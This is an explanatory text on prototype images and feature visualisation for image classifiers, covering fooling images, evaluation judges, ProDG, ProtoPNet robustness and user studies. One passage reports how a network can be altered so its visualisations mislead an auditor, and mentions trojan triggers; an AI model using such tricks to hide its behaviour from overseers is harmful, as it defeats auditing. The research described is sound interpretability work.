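If the second classifier's odds for the 4 were even before, they are now about 2,500 to 1. If the signs were unrelated, the change would typically be only about 1.4 in either direction.

The fooling images of 2014 transferred in this way. When Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune trained two networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the second gave the same label as the first to 64.4% of the ImageNet fooling images and 46.0% of the digit ones. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different architectures, the share was about 20%, still far above the 0.1% expected by chance. When Nguyen and colleagues used the average confidence of three networks, they still found images that scored at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

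Ho and colleagues' results for defended classifiers also suggest that similarity between the networks matters. One defence keeps the target classifier's early layers as they were before it saw the private photographs, so the target shares fewer learned features with the evaluation classifier. With this defence, the evaluation classifier's acceptance rate fell from 82.71% to 31.27% for rejected reconstructions, but also from 89.64% to 42.86% for good ones. Part of the first drop may therefore have occurred because the evaluation classifier recognised fewer reconstructions of any kind.

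#### A judge trained on a different task

Ho and colleagues propose replacing the evaluation classifier with Gemini. Gemini's training was broad and differed from the target classifier's, so the same patterns are less likely to affect it. They re-examined 27 combinations of attack, defence, target classifier and dataset, using Gemini's answers as the reference. The table gives three of these, followed by a separate test on CIFAR-100.

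| Classes | Generator's training images | Reconstructions showing the class | Accepted if they show it | Accepted if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | Photographs of faces | 28.37% | 94.58% | 90.09% |
| FaceScrub | Artworks of faces | 1.56% | 90.91% | 72.21% |
| Stanford Dogs | Animal photographs | 74.58% | 89.11% | 61.07% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 45.00% | 76.11% | 57.73% |

In the first row, the evaluation classifier accepted good and bad reconstructions almost equally often, so its acceptance was weak evidence of likeness. In the second row, it accepted 72.50% of all the images, although Gemini found the right person in fewer than 2% of them. It separated good from bad somewhat better on dogs and CIFAR-100, which are closer to the usual class prototypes, but it still accepted more than half of the bad images.

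All these figures depend on Gemini's judgement, which Ho and colleagues compared with people's. Four people judged each of 300 reconstructions, and the comparison used the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95.16% of the images that people had accepted, but also 22.88% of those they had rejected. In another comparison with human judgement, the error rate for bad images was 15.13% for Gemini and 43.70% for the evaluation classifiers. The classifiers' rate is nearly three times Gemini's but well below the figures in the table, perhaps because this comparison covers a different mix of attacks.

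One could ask the same question about a prototype of a 5 shown next to four real 5s. Asking the judge to name the digit without revealing the intended class would be a stricter test, as it is with human judges. The judge should also not be used in the search.

### Checking the activations inside the classifier

Some newer methods check how the classifier processes an optimised image as well as what score it gives. *Prototype Generation* (Tagade and Rumbelow, 2023) responds to the criticism that optimised images produce unnatural activations inside the network. An example of this criticism is *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023), which reports that networks process such images very differently from ordinary ones.

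Prototype Generation, an entry described in *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), optimises an image's pixels to give a class a high logit. It penalises fine detail only weakly and applies random geometric transformations during the optimisation. The transformations make adversarial noise less effective, because a pattern that depends on exact pixel positions loses much of its effect when the image moves. Another term in the objective makes the images for a class differ from one another.

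Tagade and Rumbelow then compare the internal activations their prototypes produce with those produced by natural images, and report that the prototypes follow natural activation paths. Following these paths is a stricter requirement than a high final score, because an image could reach the right class through an unusual combination of features.

Even natural activations don't guarantee a natural appearance. Asperti (2026), in *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, altered AI-generated paintings to change their codes in CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with text. No pixel changed by more than 5% of the brightness range, and the changes were almost invisible. On a two-dimensional map of the codes, where human and AI-generated paintings largely separate, four example paintings still moved by 0.21 to 0.47, although their starting positions along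 the main axis differed by only 0.48. The experiment targeted only CLIP's final code, and imitating natural activations in every layer at once would probably be harder.

*Prototype Generation* presents its images as a way to reveal biases and misleading correlations that a model has learned. The competition tested a related use, finding trojans, which are hidden rules that make a classifier return a chosen class whenever a certain trigger appears. People looked at each method's images and picked the trigger from eight options. The entry's description warns that the method may miss a trigger if the classifier has learned many natural features for the same class, so an optimised prototype can leave out a feature that strongly affects the classifier. Finding the trigger would then probably require generating more images at once and tuning the diversity term carefully.

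Two other methods use real images. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts the search from a real photograph instead of a blank image. *VITAL* (2025) aligns the image's features with those of reference images from the ImageNet training data. To evaluate the results, *VITAL* uses CLIP to compare each image with text descriptions of the classes and find the closest match. Since CLIP learned from text and not from ImageNet's labels, it should share fewer errors with the target classifier than a second ImageNet classifier would.

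### Prototypes of parts with ProDG

*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) searches the inputs of FLUX.1-schnell, a large text-to-image generator. It needs a trained classifier but none of the classifier's training data, so it suits medical and other restricted datasets. The prototypes represent individual channels of the classifier's last feature map rather than whole classes. For dogs, they show features such as ears, noses and fur.

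The search maximises purity, the share of the response that comes from one channel. Purity is the channel's value divided by the length of the vector of all channel values, measured at the point in the image where that channel responds most strongly. For two channels with values of 3 and 4, the length is 5 and the second channel's purity is 0.8.

1. Use the class names as prompts to generate images. For each channel, choose the class name whose images have the highest purity.
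2. Rotate the axes of the feature space so that each channel responds to a more distinct feature.
3. Adjust the numerical version of each prompt to raise the purity further, with penalties for moving far from the original class name and for producing the same image repeatedly.
4. Alternate between the second and third steps.
5. To explain a classification, select the channels that contribute most to the predicted class and show their images.

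The rotation doesn't affect the classifier's predictions, because Borycki and colleagues apply the reverse rotation in its final layer. They describe this as a guarantee of faithfulness, but it doesn't show that the pictures represent what the channels detect. In the example with two channels, rotating the axes can turn the values (3, 4) into (0, 5), which raises the purity from 0.8 to 1 without changing the picture. The same rotation has to work for all the channels, which limits this effect, but some of the increase in purity may still come from moving the axes to suit the generator's images.

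In a user study with ImageNet pictures, participants chose which of two sets of prototypes better matched an image. They were right 73% of the time with ProDG, compared with 57% and 59% for two earlier methods that take their prototypes from real images. One of the ProDG sets started from class names that strongly activated the channels, and the other from random class names. Participants may therefore have recognised objects that FLUX drew for the names, in which case their accuracy would be weak evidence of how well the search had captured the classifier's features.

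Borycki and colleagues acknowledge that the method inherits the generator's biases and may fail on subjects the generator can't produce. For a specialised field such as medical imaging, a researcher would need a generator trained on that kind of image.

### Comparing decoding and optimising

Decoding turns a chosen latent vector into an image, which the classifier may or may not assign to the intended class. Optimisation searches for an image that the classifier does assign to that class, but doesn't specify what the image should look like. The table compares decoding with the two kinds of search.

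| | Decoding a chosen code | Optimising pixels | Optimising a generator's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it guarantees | The image is the decoder's output for a known code | The target classifier returns the intended class, if the search succeeds | The same, with an image that the generator can produce |
| Typical failure | The classifier returns another class | The image scores highly but is unrecognisable | The image is realistic but shows the wrong thing, or details added by the generator |
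| Does the round trip reveal the failure? | Yes, if the class is wrong | No | No |
| Most useful check | The target classifier | People who don't know the intended class | People, or a judge trained on a different task |

Basic decoding does not ensure that the classifier will assign a prototype to its intended class, so a wrong class is useful evidence about the prototype. Optimisation adjusts the image until the classifier agrees, so the right class shows only that the search succeeded.

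Optimisation is also slower, because each image needs its own search. Different starting images or codes can lead to different results, so a single optimised prototype may show only one of several ways to get a high score.

The two methods also work well together. If the classifier assigns a decoded 4 to the 9s, a researcher can start from the handwritten code and search for the smallest change that makes the classifier return a 4. Changing ten numbers in a code leaves less room for hidden patterns than changing 784 separate pixels. If a small change to the code opens the gap at the top of the digit, the original code was probably slightly off. If the label changes while the picture looks the same, the classifier is probably responding to a subtle artefact. If no code within the range of real 4s gives a 4, the decoder probably can't produce an image that the classifier labels as a 4, and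 it needs to be improved before anyone adjusts the code further.

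## What a prototype image says about the classifier

A code records only part of an image, so the decoder fills in the rest from what it learned on its own training images. The classifier may therefore ignore a convincing background, pose or texture in a prototype, even when it assigns the prototype to the intended class.

### Details that come from the decoder

Suppose a linear classifier gives each two-pixel image a score equal to its first pixel and ignores the second, so A = (1, 0). In the decoder's training images, both pixels have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The best linear decoder, ΣAᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹, is then (1, 0.8), so a code of 2 decodes to the image (2, 1.6). The 1.6 comes entirely from the training images, and if their pixels had been uncorrelated, the same code would have decoded to (2, 0). The classifier gives both images a score of 2, so checking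 that a decoded image returns the original code can't show that the second pixel is irrelevant.

The frontal pose of the 530 faces that Yang and colleagues decoded may be a detail of this kind. Optimised prototypes have the same problem if the search uses a generator. Fel and colleagues consider it impossible to separate the classifier's contribution from the generator's in such images, and *VITAL* makes the same criticism.

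Both papers search without a generator but still use information from real images. Fel and colleagues' method, MACO, fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at its average over a set of natural images. *VITAL* matches the features of real images of the class, so its images can include a background that most of the real ones share. It can reduce this effect by weighting each feature by its relevance to the class score.

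### Checks that separate the decoder from the classifier

One check is to train several decoders on different images while keeping the classifier and the code fixed. In the two-pixel example, decoders trained on correlated and uncorrelated pixels would agree on the first pixel and disagree on the second. A detail that appears with only one decoder probably comes from that decoder, because the classifier was the same each time. A detail that appears with all of them could still come from a pattern shared by the image sets, such as cows usually being photographed on grass. Pasting the cows onto random backgrounds before training one of the decoders would remove that pattern from its training images.

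A decoder that also takes random noise, such as Teterwak and colleagues' generator, can produce many images from one code. *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (2021) does this with a diffusion model that receives a network's 2,048-number code. It also encodes each generated image to check that the closest match is the code used to generate it. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) uses the same framework and, like Rombach and colleagues, attributes to the code only what the samples share. A detail that varies between samples therefore isn't part of the prototype.

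A detail that stays the same across resampled images is harder to interpret. In the two-pixel example, a decoder with noise would produce values for the second pixel that average 1.6, with a standard deviation of 0.6. If the correlation were 0.99, the average would be 1.98 and the standard deviation 0.14. The second pixel would then look like a stable part of the prototype, even though the classifier ignores it. Resampling shows what the decoder can predict from the code, which may include details that are only correlated with the features the classifier uses.

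Another check replaces the classifier's weights with random ones. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies a version of this test, which Adebayo and colleagues devised for saliency maps (pictures that highlight the pixels behind a decision). The paper randomises the network layer by layer, starting with the last, and compares the new maps with the original. The correlation between them fell below 0.5, as it should if the maps depend on what the network has learned.

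For a decoded prototype, the researcher has to train a new decoder on the random classifier's outputs and choose the code again by the same procedure. A code written by hand goes straight to the decoder, so the old decoder would produce the same image whatever happened to the classifier. If the random classifier leads to nearly the same image, that counts against the prototype. This could easily happen with class means, because a random classifier still gives different outputs for different images. The mean code of real 5s may therefore decode to a recognisable 5 simply because the researcher selected 5s.

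The most direct way to check whether the classifier relies on a detail of the prototype is to alter that detail and classify the image again. In the example, changing the second pixel from 1.6 to 0 leaves the score at 2, so that pixel doesn't matter. In a real prototype, the researcher might paint over the grass behind a cow. If the logit for "cow" hardly changes, the grass in the prototype is not evidence that the classifier relies on grass. The logit is a better measure than the probability, which may stay close to 100% even when the logit falls a lot.

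Any edit can disturb a classifier, so this test should include an edit of the same size elsewhere in the image for comparison. Either of two features, such as horns or a muzzle, may also be enough for the classifier, in which case the score may not fall until both are removed. Repeating the edits on real images would show whether the result holds beyond the prototype.

### Similar codes for images that look different

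Some models show real images as their prototypes, which removes the decoder's contribution altogether. ProtoPNet, for example, classifies an image by comparing the codes of its parts with learned prototype vectors. At the end of training, each vector moves to the code of a patch from a real training image, and that patch becomes its picture. The similarity score for two codes a distance d apart is

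log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

where ε is a small constant. If ε is negligible, the score is 0.7 at a distance of 1 and 3.9 at a distance of 0.02.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether a high score means that two patches look alike to people. They trained ProtoPNets on photographs of 200 bird species. In the first experiment, they took a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that the network had matched to a sensible part of the bird, such as the head. They searched for noise that would move the match elsewhere, changing no pixel by more than 8/255 (about 3%) of the brightness range.

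In one example, the network matched the prototype of a head to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the real head had received. The search for noise that would move at least one of an image's five best-matching prototypes succeeded for 99.5% of 200 test images with one network and 93.0% with another. Adversarial training reduced these success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 75.8% to 56.3% for the first network and from 79.6% to 58.8% for the second.

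In the second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues used strong JPEG compression instead of crafted noise. They compressed the images of 100 of the 200 species and trained new networks. The compression is barely visible, but when they tested uncompressed versions of these images, the similarity scores dropped sharply. One network's accuracy fell from 80.2% on a test set compressed in the same way to 44.8% on the original test set. If its accuracy on the other 100 species stayed at about 80%, it must have fallen to around 10% on the species whose training images were compressed.

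The network had evidently learned to use compression as a sign of certain species. Its prototypes still showed ordinary parts of birds, so a person looking at them would not have suspected this. The JPEG result is more worrying than the crafted noise because it could arise by accident, for instance if two hospitals save their scans in different formats. Compressing random training images from every species largely fixed the problem. The same type of network then scored 74.7% on the compressed test set and 76.3% on the original one. Hoffmann and colleagues call for caution but do not dispute that such prototypes are generally useful.

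### The reliability of feature visualisation

Feature visualisation is activation maximisation applied to any unit of a network, including a class score. Geirhos and colleagues first showed that someone with access to the network can make its visualisations misleading. They added a small circuit to Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, with a detector that distinguishes real photographs from the artificial images that arise during activation maximisation. In one example, the altered unit responds to feathers in photographs, but activation maximisation produces an image of a doughnut. When they altered the whole last layer in this way, ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

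A second method, which needed no detector, made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce almost the same image, with no change in accuracy. A company could in principle use such tricks to hide a model's behaviour from an auditor. Geirhos and colleagues accept that this may rarely be plausible and treat the tricks mainly as proof that the image need not reflect the model's behaviour.

They then examined an ordinary Inception-V1. For each class, they compared the activations for the optimised image with those for real images in every layer. They used a scale where 1 is the similarity between two real images of the same class and 0 is the similarity between real images of different classes. The optimised images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and higher in the last third. In most layers, the activations for an optimised cat image therefore resembled those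 for real cat images about as little as the activations for real images of other classes did.

The same measurement works for decoded prototypes. A score near 0 in the middle and later layers would count against a prototype, since those layers respond to parts of objects. A high score is necessary but not sufficient. Tagade and Rumbelow's prototypes reportedly pass a similar check. Passing would be weaker evidence for *VITAL*'s images, because *VITAL* optimises them to match real features.

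#### What the highest-scoring image leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that the images with the highest and lowest scores can say very little about the rest of a function. Consider two classifiers for images with two pixels between 0 and 1:

f(x) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

h(x) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

Both classifiers give their highest score, 1, to the white image (1, 1) and their lowest, 0, to the black image (0, 0), so their optimised prototypes are identical. But the first classifier gives the image (1, 0) a score of 0.9, while the second gives it 0.1.

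Someone who knows only the two extreme images and their scores can guess the halfway score for any input and be wrong by at most half the range. The proof shows that for neural networks in general, no method of reading the images guarantees a smaller error. Even knowing that the function is linear doesn't help, unless the input has only one dimension.

This is a worst-case result, so real networks may be more predictable. It also concerns images with extreme scores, and decoded prototypes usually don't have them. But a single decoded prototype shows the classifier's response to only that image, so its response to other images is still unknown. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining it with real examples.

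### Whether such images help people predict a network

If a prototype explains a classifier, seeing it should help people predict how the classifier responds to new images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on channels inside Inception-V1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw reference images for a channel and then chose which of two photographs activated it strongly. The references were either optimised images or the photographs that activated the channel most.

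Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, used a more demanding task. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and chose the copy that activated the channel more. Guessing gives 50% accuracy in both tasks.

| Study and references shown | Participants | Optimised images | Real images | No images |
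|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, several references | 10 | 82% | 92% | Near 50% |
| Borowski and colleagues, one reference | 23 | 65% | 73% | Not tested |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, nine references | 323 in all | 67% | 66% to 67% | 60% |

The optimised images therefore helped, but real photographs helped more in the first task and about as much in the second. In the second task, having any kind of reference improved people's results by only about seven points. Experts did no better than other participants in the first study.

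A much larger study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), gave a less favourable result. More than 1,900 people did the first task on nine networks. Real photographs helped them more than optimised images did for every network, and the newest networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet (also called Inception-V1). The photographs in these tests were the most extreme in ImageNet. When the researchers used slightly less extreme ones for two networks, accuracy fell almost to chance with optimised images and also dropped sharply with real photographs.

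These studies mostly concern unnamed units inside a network. With a named class, people may be able to predict much of what the classifier will do from the name alone. The studies also used optimised images, so they don't measure how much a decoded prototype would help.

#### Replies and later methods

One reply is that the studies tested an old method, a 2017 technique that Olah and colleagues had developed largely on GoogLeNet. Fel and colleagues tested the newer MACO with 174 people, using the task with covered photographs and the class scores of three networks. Participants did significantly better with MACO's images than with images from the older method, which gave no significant advantage over seeing no images.

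This supports the view that better images can be better explanations. But the experiment had no group that saw real photographs, so it doesn't show whether MACO closes the gap that the earlier studies found. Fel and colleagues also warn that a realistic image doesn't necessarily explain the classifier. If a classifier relies on an unnatural pattern, an image that shows the pattern may have to look unnatural too.

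*VITAL* reports a study with 58 people, who rated how well each image matched its class name and described other images in their own words. Its images received more high ratings than those of earlier methods, and the descriptions were closer to the true class names. These tasks measure whether people can recognise the class, not whether they can predict what the network will do, so a picture of a typical dog could score well even if the network identifies dogs by their leads.

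The two papers also report very different results for MACO. In Fel and colleagues' tests, other classifiers recognised between 82% and 97% of the MACO images made for a ResNetV2. In *VITAL*'s tests, a ResNet50 assigned 29.4% of the MACO images made for it to the intended class, compared with 99.9% of *VITAL*'s own images. The networks and settings differ, so neither result describes the method in general.

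### Classifying real images with prototypes

To test whether prototypes are good enough to classify real images, a researcher encodes both with the same network, then assigns each real image to the class of the most similar prototype.

In *Can Synthetic Images Serve as Effective and Efficient Class Prototypes?*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried this with CLIP's image encoder. A language model wrote ten detailed descriptions of each class, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 turned them into pictures. They averaged the codes of each class's pictures and also combined codes from several crops of each image. The baseline compared generated and real images without the detailed descriptions or the crops. The table shows accuracy with the largest of four encoders.

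| Dataset | Full method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 57.5% | 54.1% |
| Flowers | 61.4% | 51.9% |
| Pets | 77.4% | 72.7% |
| ImageNet | 59.7% | 56.5% |
| Food | 79.0% | 75.4% |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 56.2% | 27.8% |

An accuracy of 59.7% on the 1,000 ImageNet classes shows that generated pictures can be useful prototypes, although Shi and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP's usual comparison with text is more accurate. Stable Diffusion drew the pictures from descriptions without using a target classifier, so the accuracy would be the same whichever classifier they were claimed to depict. It therefore doesn't show that the pictures reveal how any particular classifier represents a class.

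An unfaithful prototype can even score better on the test than a faithful one. For the classifier that relies on a hospital's label, a faithful prototype would show that label and be useless for classifying scans from other hospitals, while a picture of the disease itself would work well.

Average accuracy can also hide a prototype that is completely wrong. For the dog breed "boxer", the language model might describe a muscular man in red gloves. Shi and colleagues corrected the images that showed obviously wrong categories, but this changed accuracy on pets by at most 1.5 points with any encoder, and lowered it with one of them.

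To test faithfulness, the researcher should use the target classifier's own codes and compare the labels the prototypes give with the classifier's predictions, not the true labels. The images it misclassifies are the most informative. If it misclassifies 100 of 1,000 images, prototypes that always gave the true label would agree with it on 900 but on none of the errors. Prototypes that reproduced many of those errors would capture something specific to the classifier. The comparison should include prototypes made for another classifier, since different classifiers often make the same mistakes.

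### One prototype or several

A single image best represents a class whose members vary around one typical form, such as 1s with slightly different slants. It is less suitable for a class with separate forms, such as barred and unbarred 7s, because an average may fall between them and an example of one form leaves out the other. Shi and colleagues could average several pictures because they needed only a code for comparison, not an image for people to look at.

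A researcher can measure how much of a class a prototype covers by encoding real images of that class and counting those whose codes are closer to it than to any other class's prototype. Suppose that 70 of 100 real 7s have no bar, and the prototype has none either. If it covers 68 of the plain 7s and 12 of the barred ones, it covers 80% of the class but only 40% of the barred 7s. The researcher should therefore count each cluster of codes separately.

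Adding a prototype for the barred cluster should raise the 12 substantially. If it does, both images belong in the result, along with the share of real 7s each represents, so that readers don't mistake the rarer form for the usual one. If the new image looks barred but covers hardly any more of the barred 7s, the bar may be a detail the decoder added. Painting out the bar and checking the logit for 7 would help settle this.
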